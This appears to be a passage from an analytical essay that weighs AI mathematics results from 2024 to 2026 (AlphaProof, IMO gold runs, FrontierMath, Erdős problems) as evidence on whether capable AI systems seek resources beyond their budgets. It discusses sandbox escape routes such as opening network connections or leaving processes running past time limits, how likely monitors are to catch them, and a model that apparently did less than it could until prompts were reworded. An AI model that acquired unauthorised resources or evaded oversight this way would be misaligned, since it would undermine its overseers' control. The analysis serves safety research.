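There was some dispute about whether the translation of Problem 6 gave away the answer. A commenter on *AI achieves silver medal standard solving international*, a LessWrong post about the result, pointed out that the formal statement DeepMind published already contains the number 2, the answer contestants had to find. Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, had said in the chat-server discussion that the system received a statement with a blank where the answer belonged. The team had also taken steps to stop AlphaProof from filling the blank with something that changed the kind of objects the equation compared.

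According to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a reader quoted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro generate hundreds of candidate answers, with the help of Python code, for the problems that required an answer as well as a proof. The correct answer was among the candidates every time. The number 2 was therefore a guess by a general language model, not a product of AlphaProof's own search.

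### What the systems could have acquired

Of the four conditions, opportunity was almost absent in this set-up. AlphaProof's network produced proof steps, which went to Lean. AlphaGeometry 2's language model produced the names of points and the conditions that determine them, in a notation that can express only geometry. Neither system could open an account, start a machine or send a message.

Lean is a full programming language, so AlphaProof might in principle have produced, by chance, code with some effect outside the proof. But its training rewarded only finished proofs and did not encourage it to look for such effects. Gemini 1.5 Pro had more freedom because it could run Python, though how much more depends on the sandbox in which the code ran. But it only had to make short guesses, and it guessed correctly, so extra computing power would have helped it very little.

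AlphaProof could have benefited from more computing, at least on the problems that took days. With another week, it might also have solved one of the combinatorics problems, though the likelihood is unknown. But its network could not detect this benefit, because its input was the goal that remained to be proved and included no information about time or the number of processors. AlphaGeometry 2's language model received the problem and three lists of facts: those the engine could prove, those it could prove if it assumed the conclusion, and those that held numerically in the diagram.

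The systems had so little opportunity to take resources that their ability to do so, and the chance of anyone detecting it, hardly matter. The engineers who managed the machines would probably have noticed a large unexplained increase in use, but no part of either system could have caused one. Even on the generous assumption that observers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching a system disposed to take resources, the lack of any such report would lower the probability of that disposition only from 50% to 49.97%.

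This is almost no evidence for or against claim B, that an unbounded maximiser with the means would seek resources, because AlphaProof lacked the means. In one respect, AlphaProof is closer to the machine in the story than a modern chatbot is. Its training rewarded finished proofs and gave no weight to human welfare, property or the wishes of whoever set the problem. In this it resembles the AI that Yudkowsky imagined in 2001, which had a theorem as its only supergoal.

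Suppose engineers added a move to the game that rented another thousand processors, then trained the system on problems where that move helped. A search optimized only to finish proofs would presumably learn to use it, and the 2024 result gives no reason to expect otherwise.

AlphaProof also does not test Claim C, that training for success on long tasks tends to produce resource-seeking. Cotra's argument for the claim is that reinforcement learning strengthens generally useful habits, but it can only strengthen behaviour that a system sometimes produces. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems, but no action available to it could have gained it more time or tools, so its training could not have taught it to seek them.

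The result counts against claim A, that capability alone leads systems to seek resources. AlphaProof solved a problem that only five of the 609 contestants solved, yet it is a narrow search system with no aims beyond finding the proof. Claim A allows no exceptions, so one clear counterexample is enough to refute it.

### The objection that AlphaProof was not a general agent

People who worry about instrumental convergence can reasonably reply that they never had a system like AlphaProof in mind. Bostrom's thesis concerns agents that can make plans about the world, and AlphaProof could make plans only about proofs. AlphaZero, from which it descends, plays chess far better than any person and has never tried to stop anyone from switching it off, but all it can do is move pieces. Omohundro's chess-playing robot was supposed to resist being switched off because it could act outside the game and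 understood how being switched off would affect its chances of winning.

The objection is correct, so nobody should cite the 2024 olympiad as evidence that a prediction of catastrophe failed. But if AlphaProof falls outside the thesis because it is not a general agent, then the danger in the story comes from giving the task to a system that can act in the wider world, not from asking a machine for a hard proof. Someone who wanted only theorems could avoid that danger by building a better AlphaProof. This is close to Drexler's picture of AI as bounded services.

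It is less certain how far that approach can go. The narrow systems of 2024 depended on people to translate the problems and on a general language model to guess the answers, and they earned no marks in combinatorics. Buzzard doubted at the time that their success would carry over to research, because olympiad problems can be solved with a small, well-defined list of techniques. He mentioned that Lean's mathematical library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which could serve as the next competition, but dismissed the idea as ridiculous. A proof arrived two years later, and the AI involved was Claude, a general language model.

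Meanwhile, developers had been giving their provers more to do than choose the next proof step. Google DeepMind used Gemini directly, without Lean, for its gold-level score at the 2025 olympiad. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 learned to call tools during training and solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). By 2026, Aarhus University described the strongest mathematical systems as typically agents built on general language models. One of them, AlphaProof Nexus, still writes its proofs in Lean, as AlphaProof did, but works autonomously for hours or days. Developers made these changes because they produced better mathematics, but some of the changes also gave the systems more opportunity to seek resources beyond their budgets.

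## Gold-level scores at the 2025 olympiad

In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 finished one point short of gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025, two general language models reached the gold-medal score. One was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model Gemini reasons for longer before it answers. The other was an experimental reasoning model that OpenAI did not name or release at the time. Each solved the first five problems, scored nothing on the sixth and finished with 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

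Google described its result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced his company's result in a series of posts, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

The score was higher than in 2024, but the problems the models solved were not harder. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the first five problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Because the 2025 contest had no problem rated between 25 and 50, it could not show whether the language models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

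### Conditions and grading

Both models read the official problem statements and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean. Both companies say their models kept to the contest's two 4.5-hour sessions.

Wei said that OpenAI's model had no tools or internet access. His colleague Noam Brown added that it did not look up documents while it worked. Luong and Lockhart don't mention tools or the internet, but they say Google gave Gemini general hints on how to approach olympiad problems and "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions to mathematics problems. They don't say whether Gemini could consult this collection during the contest or had only trained on it.

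The olympiad's coordinators, who mark the contestants' scripts, graded Google's solutions. OpenAI did not enter officially and instead hired former medallists, three of whom marked each proof and had to agree. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, Google's Thang Luong objected that nobody had marked OpenAI's proofs under the olympiad's official guidelines. OpenAI's Brown replied that the olympiad had invited the company only to a version of the contest in Lean, and that it declined because it was working on reasoning in natural language.

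Official grading may also have been less formal than usual. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to judge solutions on the spot. Marking normally involves confidential marking schemes and discussion among several coordinators. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who helped set and grade the problems, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best".

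This dispute has little bearing on whether the proofs are correct, since both companies published them and anyone can check them. The larger problem is that nobody outside the companies checked how they ran the models. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the olympiad could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or whether people had intervened. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold* (Marcus and Davis, 2025) states that the olympiad supervised Google's run, which is hard to reconcile with Dolinar's statement. If either model had done something improper while working, the public would have learned of it only from the company that ran it.

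### Parallel reasoning and the clock

A time limit caps how long one chain of reasoning can run, but not how many chains run at once. If a company runs a thousand copies of a model for 4.5 hours each, it gets 4,500 hours of reasoning, more than six months' worth, in a single session.

The simplest way to use many copies is best-of-*n*, in which the model makes *n* separate attempts at a problem and submits the one it judges strongest. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, 32 attempts raise that chance to about 48%. The model still has to pick out the correct attempt, and the gain shrinks if all the attempts make the same mistake.

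Parallel reasoning can go further by letting the attempts share what they find. Luong and Lockhart say that Deep Think explores several possible solutions at the same time and combines them before giving a final answer. For example, one line of reasoning might prove a useful lemma that another uses to finish the proof. Brown said in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a Sequoia Capital interview with the team, that OpenAI's system also had a "multi-agent component", but he would not describe the techniques.

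Tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, suggest how much the set-up matters. MathArena, which tests models on new competition problems, had it make 32 attempts at each problem and judge them against each other in a knockout tournament. Epoch AI estimates that this took 10 to 100 times as much computing. The model averaged 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang then reported that the same model had solved the first five problems when they took it through a multi-step procedure. Marcus notes that their instructions also included hints for two of the problems.

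Neither company disclosed how much computing its gold-level run took. Brown declined to give Reuters a figure but called it "very expensive", according to a copy of the agency's report on GDN Online. Luong and Lockhart give only the time limit. Readers can't tell from this whether either model used a hundred or a million times as much computing as an ordinary chatbot answer.

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former olympiad gold medallist, warned against comparing results obtained under such different conditions. He wrote that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help people give it and how they report the results. He imagined a team leader changing the rules for the six students on a national team. The leader might speed up time for the students so that a 4.5-hour exam lasts months for them. The leader might also let all six work on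 the same problem and share their progress, nudge them away from dead ends, and submit only their best solution. If they failed, the leader might quietly withdraw the team. Students who could not reliably win bronze under normal rules might win gold under some of these. Tao said he would not comment on any company's own report of its result unless the company had disclosed its methods before the contest.

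Mowshowitz accepted the objection but thought it mattered mainly for comparisons between models. He argued that most high-school students would still score zero with nearly all of that help, and that an AI can also run many copies at once outside a contest.

Both points are fair, but neither suggests resource-seeking. In Tao's example, the team leader provides every advantage and the students obtain none themselves. As far as anyone has reported, the same was true of the models in 2025. OpenAI's staff decided how many lines of reasoning to run in parallel and for how long, so even a run that used a very large amount of compute stayed within the limits they had set.

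### General models in a closed setting

The objection that AlphaProof was not a general agent is much weaker for these models. A general language model has been trained on text about data centres, cloud accounts and passwords, and it can write a program or a persuasive email as readily as a proof. It can also describe its own progress. Brown said he could not follow the OpenAI model's proofs, but could tell how well it was doing because it wrote "good" a lot when confident and used many question marks when unsure.

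In this respect the 2025 models are much closer to the machine in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, which has to understand the world well enough to take it over. But OpenAI's model could only receive a problem and produce text for staff or other copies of the model to read. If it had written a program to rent more processors, nothing would have run the program. Gemini was probably in the same position, though Google has said less about its set-up.

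This restriction came from the way people ran the model, and they could remove it without improving the model's mathematics. OpenAI's team stressed that it had used general techniques and hoped to build them into other products, including the company's agents. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three people on the core team, said in the Sequoia Capital interview that they used the same infrastructure as their colleagues and nothing built specifically for the olympiad. The same abilities could therefore soon appear in a system with a browser and a command line, which would have much more opportunity to take resources.

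Training is harder to assess. Claim C is that training for success on long tasks tends to produce resource-seeking, and OpenAI's model was a step towards such training. Brown said its predecessor o1 thought for seconds, while this model thought for hours. Wei said the team had extended reinforcement learning beyond tasks with answers a program can check to tasks where success is hard to verify. But OpenAI has not said what the model could do during training. If it could only write text then too, the training could have rewarded persistence, or proofs that looked convincing to a judge, but not acquiring more processors.

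### The problem neither model solved

Problem 6 is the most interesting case because both models failed to solve it and might have had a use for more resources. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 by 2025 grid, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. Leaving the diagonal uncovered and filling the rest with strips takes 4,048 tiles. The right answer is 2,112, and a solution must prove that no smaller number works. Only six of the 630 contestants earned full marks on it.

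Hsu said that OpenAI's team "threw a lot of compute at problem six", but the model ended with "No answer". While it worked, it often wrote remarks such as "Seems hard". Wei said that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, which he found encouraging because earlier models tended to invent convincing but false proofs. Marcus asked whether each system had given up, produced part of a solution or made up nonsense, and Google has not explained which of these Gemini did. Epoch AI infers that no AI system even found the number 2,112, because none received the partial credit that MathArena's marking scheme gave for a construction that reaches it.

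Whether more computing would have helped depends on the chance of solving the problem in a single attempt, which nobody knows. By the best-of-*n* formula, if that chance was one in a thousand, 3,000 independent attempts would include a correct one about 95% of the time. If it was one in a billion, reaching 95% would take about three billion attempts. Wei thought the problem was out of reach for the models of the time, and he doubted that he could solve it himself with months to think and a big hint. A tool might have helped more than extra processors, since a short program can find the best tilings of small grids and perhaps reveal the pattern, but OpenAI's model was not allowed to use tools.

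Unlike AlphaProof, OpenAI's model had some information that it was failing, so it could have recognised that more time or a tool would help. An attempt to get either was also fairly likely to be noticed, because Wei stayed up to read the model's partial progress as it came in and Hsu monitored the systems' stability. But the model had no way to get more resources, so the fact that it took none is almost no evidence about what it would do with a network connection.

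The model could, however, have written a request for another hour, and Wei was there to read it. The team mentioned no such request, which is slight evidence that the model was not inclined to make one. The evidence is slight because the model may have had no information about its time limit and may have been trained to output only a proof or an admission of failure.

The words "No answer" might seem to be evidence that the model was not a maximiser, the kind of system claim B concerns. Under the olympiad's rules, a wrong proof loses no points and an incomplete one may earn a point, as it did for 45 contestants on this problem. A system that maximised only its olympiad score would have submitted something.

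But the model may have learned to maximise a different score. Suppose its training gave 1 for a correct proof, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong proof. A proof with probability *p* of being correct would then score 2*p* − 1 on average, so a pure maximiser would give no answer whenever *p* was below one half. It would still seek more computing power if that could lift *p* above one half. OpenAI has not published the scoring it used, and Wei declined to describe the set-up in detail, so the admission of failure may have come from the procedure that compared attempts. The admission is therefore compatible with either kind of system.

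Longer problems would give a system more reason to seek resources. Contestants have an average of 1.5 hours per problem, whereas Wei estimated that a research result takes about 1,500 hours. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made the same comparison and said that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon (quoted in Willison, July 2025).

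### The 2026 olympiad

At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies claimed perfect scores of 42 points: Huawei for its system Celia, and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, for its model dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu says that the olympiad's organisers graded its solutions, but the organisers do not appear to have confirmed either score publicly. Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026), published several days after the announcement, cites only the company for the claim about grading. Xiaohongshu also says that the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or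 choosing among several solutions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). That would rule out some of the help in Tao's example, but the system could still have made many attempts and chosen among them itself. Neither company has published how many attempts its system made or how much computing it used.

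## FrontierMath scores from 2024 to 2026

Nobody outside the companies knows how much computing went into the olympiad results. We know more about FrontierMath, a benchmark of mostly unpublished mathematics problems, because its maker, Epoch AI, runs many of the tests itself and publishes the limit it puts on each attempt. Researchers have also raised that limit and measured the effect on the scores. Their results are the best available evidence on the benefit condition, which is met if more resources would have helped a system succeed.

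### The problems

Over 70 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath, according to *Thinking Machines* (2025). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check, typically a large integer or a complicated expression, so a model is very unlikely to guess it. The model is scored only on its answer and does not have to give a proof.

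In one of Epoch's published sample problems, the solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 such that the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) breaks up into at least three simpler curves, not all of them straight lines. A few further conditions determine *p*, and the answer is *p*(19). The hard part is realising that a rescaled Chebyshev polynomial, from a family mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century, has the required property. A few lines of code then produce the 25-digit answer.

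### Scores and corrections

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored just over 25%. It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reports that a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong that the contributing mathematicians had not known about the funding, and that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50. OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them.

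TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. Both the model and the problem set had changed since December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute or a more powerful scaffold (the program that passes a model its problem and runs its code). Outsiders can't tell how much of the 25% came from extra compute.

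The best score on Tier 4 in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). That autumn, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 unpublished problems, or 13%, in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a comparison of three compute-intensive systems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then reached 19%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026, according to *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives no sign that this helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back, a difference that was not statistically significant.

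In May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, solved 23 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 48%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's overview *AI in math* lists no later Tier 4 result, but includes a separate benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems that Epoch announced on 1 September.

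The last two scores are not directly comparable because Epoch revised the problem set after the first of them, when an AI-assisted review found many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the version released on 12 June, in which Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of these are public, so Astra's 97.6% presumably means it solved 40 of the other 41.

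Up to 19 of the 25 problems the co-mathematician missed may therefore have been faulty. In that extreme case, it solved 23 of 29 sound problems, or 79%, and the rise to 97.6% would be much smaller than it looks. The corrections can't explain the earlier rise from about 5% to 48%, because those scores came from essentially the same set of problems, including the faulty ones.

### How Epoch runs a model

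Epoch sets its limit in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. In the standard set-up, a model may use up to 1,000,000 tokens per problem, counting input and output. Once it reaches 660,000, it has to submit an answer in its next message. At 1,000,000, the scaffold ends the conversation, even if the model has not submitted anything. The model can run Python code, but each piece of code can run for at most 30 seconds on ordinary hardware and can't use variables from earlier pieces.

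Epoch AI states these limits in its instructions to every model, so each model starts with the information that its token budget is finite and that it loses the point if it runs out. AlphaProof never had this information. If a model wants anything, it has a reason to want more tokens and enough information to recognise that reason.

A model taking FrontierMath has very little opportunity to get more resources. The scaffold counts the model's usage, and the model has no command that changes the count. The Python tool is its only way to reach anything else. The instructions offer no search tool and don't mention whether the code can go online. If the sandbox allowed internet connections, a program could in principle send part of the problem to another language model. A program might also leave a process running after its 30 seconds were up. Either would be small-scale resource-seeking, and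 nobody has reported a case of either.

In some tests, models could search the web as well as run code. For the comparison in which GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, Epoch AI's staff typed the problems into the companies' web apps, which allowed both. Epoch considers this legitimate because the problems are unpublished and looking up papers is allowed. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This was within the rules, but the score alone would not have revealed it. Epoch found out by examining how the model had reached its answer.

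### What a larger budget buys

In November 2025 Epoch raised its limit from 100,000 tokens to 1 million because models were exceeding it more and more often. A month earlier, in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), Greg Burnham had compared the two limits for GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5 scored 25% with the lower limit and 29% with the higher one. But it had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of the problems, so the higher limit can't explain the whole gain, some of which was probably chance.

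Burnham also used more computing in another way, by running GPT-5 on the whole set 32 times. A single run solved 29% of the problems, two runs together solved 35%, and all 32 together solved 46%. Each doubling added less than the one before, and he guessed that the total would level off below 50% however many runs he added. He gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. Five months later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers, more than GPT-5 had solved in all 32 runs combined.

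Access to information also led to more new solutions than repetition did. ChatGPT Agent, which Burnham describes as the only system in his comparison with web search, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. The 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed one. A system seeking a resource beyond its allotted budget might therefore have benefited more from a search engine than from more processors, contrary to the thought experiment.

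A larger token limit seems to matter more for newer models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models up to 10 million tokens for each of the 12 public FrontierMath problems. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied greatly between models. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

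Few attempts used all 10 million tokens. When the models got no feedback on whether an answer was right, 94% of attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, and 6% because the budget ran out. Most failures at that level came from not finding a new idea, and more tokens would probably not have helped.

These figures can replace one guess in the earlier calculation, the 0.8 probability of benefit. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, about 12% of attempts reached a right answer only after the first million tokens. If a system limited to a million tokens would benefit from more in just those cases, and the other values stay the same, then *q*, the chance of catching a system disposed to take extra resources, falls from 0.288 to about 0.04. A clean run then lowers the probability of that disposition only from 50% to 49%, even with opportunity set at 0.9, which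 is far too high for Epoch's scaffold. The 12% may be too low, because a stuck model can't predict whether more tokens will help, and a system disposed to take them might try anyway.

Longer tasks should give a system more reason to seek resources. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in software engineering and cybersecurity, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. AISI has not tested this in mathematics, where the relation may be looser. Some Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, yet models have solved a fair number of them within Epoch's limit.

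### A system with no token limit

Google's developers tested their co-mathematician on FrontierMath under very different conditions, giving it 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens or model calls. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that divides a project among several lines of work. Each line has its own coordinator, which can start subagents to search the literature, write code or attempt a proof, and other agents review the results. The system scored 48%, while its underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% on its own. The increase therefore came from the tools, the reviewing and the extra computing, but nobody has separated how much each contributed.

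This system had more opportunity to exceed its budget than a model in Epoch's scaffold, because it could search the web and run code on separate cloud machines. But with no limit on tokens, using more of them broke no rule. To exceed its budget, the co-mathematician would have had to obtain machines or accounts that Google had not provided, or keep working past the 48 hours. Extra computing did not always help it. Its agents sometimes fell into a cycle of revision and rejection in which the reasoning got steadily worse, and early users learned to recognise this.

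To keep the problems secret, Epoch's staff entered them and collected the answers themselves, and Google's developers, who understood the system best, could not watch the workspaces during the test. This was good practice for a fair score, but it meant that fewer people than usual could notice anything odd.

### What a review of the logs could settle

Scores rose because of better models and larger budgets, and people granted every reported increase in budget. This is some further evidence against claim A, that capability alone brings resource-seeking. It is much weaker evidence on whether any model tried and failed to exceed its limit, because Epoch's scoring checks only the answer and the tests were not designed to detect resource-seeking. Epoch publishes transcripts for the public problems, but publishing the rest would reveal the private problems.

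It could publish a review of them instead. Someone with access could read the code the models ran and count the attempts to open a network connection, find a password or keep a process running past its time limit. The reviewer could release the counts and search criteria without disclosing any problems. Because the counts would include failed attempts, the calculation would largely no longer need the ability condition. The review could also report how often models hit the token limit, which would give a better estimate of benefit than 12 public problems can.

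Burnham's 32 runs of GPT-5 alone amount to 9,280 attempts. If a thorough review found no such acts, the rule of three would give an upper bound on their rate of about 0.03%, provided the attempts were independent. If GPT-5 behaves the same way every time it attempts a given problem, there are only 290 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 1%.

Both bounds would apply only inside Epoch's scaffold. The web-app runs and the co-mathematician's 48 attempts would be more informative because those systems could access much more, but reviewing them fully would probably require records that only the companies have.

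## Open problems of Paul Erdős

From late 2025, AI systems began to settle open problems, many of them posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). Unlike FrontierMath questions, which a program can mark against known answers, open problems have no known answer, so nobody can say in advance how much computing one will take, or whether any amount would be enough.

Erdős scattered his problems through papers, letters and lectures, and often offered money for solutions. Prizes ranged from a token $10 or $25 to thousands of dollars for problems he thought important or difficult, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the problems on a website. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the site lists 1,217 problems, 652 of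 them still unsolved.

The problems vary widely in difficulty. Some have occupied whole fields for decades, while others had no recorded solution because hardly anyone had looked for one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, note that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers Problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have known that it was an Erdős problem. The label "open" on Bloom's site therefore doesn't establish that a problem is unsolved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that the label roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

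### From literature searches to new proofs

In October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten Erdős problems, but a claim circulated that it had solved ten open problems itself. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the episode to an evening that month when Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University began browsing Bloom's site. He and his colleague Mark Sellke used GPT-5 as a search tool, and also found partial progress on ten other problems and a misprint in the statement of another. Because the work was a literature search, the resource that mattered was access to old papers rather than processors.

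Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, an amateur who had dropped out of college, made the same mistake on Christmas morning. Barreto announced that a language model had solved Problem 333 by itself. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper.

By 4 January 2026 the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto used Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, to confirm that the argument was logically sound. He has since stressed that it closely follows earlier work by the number theorist Carl Pomerance.

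Besides choosing the problems, people helped GPT-5.2 solve them. Barreto and Price noticed that it made little progress when told that nobody knew the answer, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proposed solution, and repeated this until he had one that looked workable. GPT-5.2 seems to have done less than it could with the budget it already had until people reworded the request, unlike the machine in the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, which never stops trying to raise its chance of a proof.

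From 2 to 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia's own checking step passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Nine of the 13 were already in the literature, and the remaining four appeared to be new.

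The other 50 technically correct answers each proved something true about a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these misreadings to ambiguous notation and to Aletheia not having been given the site's conventions. The misreadings are a mild example of an old worry about machines that take instructions literally. They took up some of the mathematicians' time but did no other harm, because Aletheia's output was a document for people to read.

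Feng and colleagues spent longer checking whether the solutions were original than checking the proofs. At one point they had nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as people found earlier ones. They think none of the four amounts to a research paper by itself. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, still gives an earlier count of five. It also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include solutions found in the existing literature and nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

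Terence Tao set up a community wiki to record which results an AI had reached alone and which with human help. He observed that in the early entries, systems working alone had mostly solved problems with short proofs by standard techniques, while harder or more original results involved more human work. Feng and colleagues counted ten new autonomous results by early February 2026, eight of them full solutions and two partial.

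A more significant result came that spring, when Price used GPT-5.4 Pro on Problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify such solutions himself. He and Barreto published the result in May with Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford and other mathematicians.

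The same month, a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that the nine statements belong to seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of those.

### The unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of the best-known problems in geometry. In 1946 Erdős asked for the largest number of pairs, *u*(*n*), that can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points in the plane.

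A row of *n* points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid has about 2*n*. Erdős got more unit pairs by rescaling the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside a grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes 1 gives about 8*n* unit pairs. Using 1,105, which is 65 × 17, doubles the count, and so does multiplying by each further prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.

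The chosen distance has to fit inside the grid, which limits how many primes one can multiply together. Erdős's construction therefore gives about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs, where *c* is a constant. Because log log *n* grows without limit, *c*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that *u*(*n*) ≤ *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as *n* grows. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is of order *n*^(4/3).

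The model's proof shows that the conjecture is false. There is a fixed number ε > 0 such that, for infinitely many *n*, some arrangement of *n* points has at least *n*^(1 + ε) unit pairs.

The proof starts from Erdős's grid. A grid point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to the complex number *a* + *bi*. Numbers of this form, called Gaussian integers, factor into primes much as ordinary integers do. They belong to the simplest of a large family of number fields, each with its own integers. A field's degree is the number of dimensions its integers need to form an evenly spaced lattice. Erdős in effect kept one field and used more and more primes, whereas the model's proof keeps the primes fixed and uses fields of higher and higher degree.

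*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version that needs only one prime, such as 101. As the degree rises, 101 splits into more and more factors. Each factor adds a new choice, as each new prime did for Erdős, so the number of elements of length 1 grows exponentially. The number of points also grows exponentially. Suppose that stage *f* has at most *A*^*f* points and at least about *B*^*f* unit pairs, with *A* and *B* fixed and *B* larger than *A*. Then the number of pairs is at least about the number of points raised to the power log *B*/log *A*, which is greater than 1 and does not depend on *f*.

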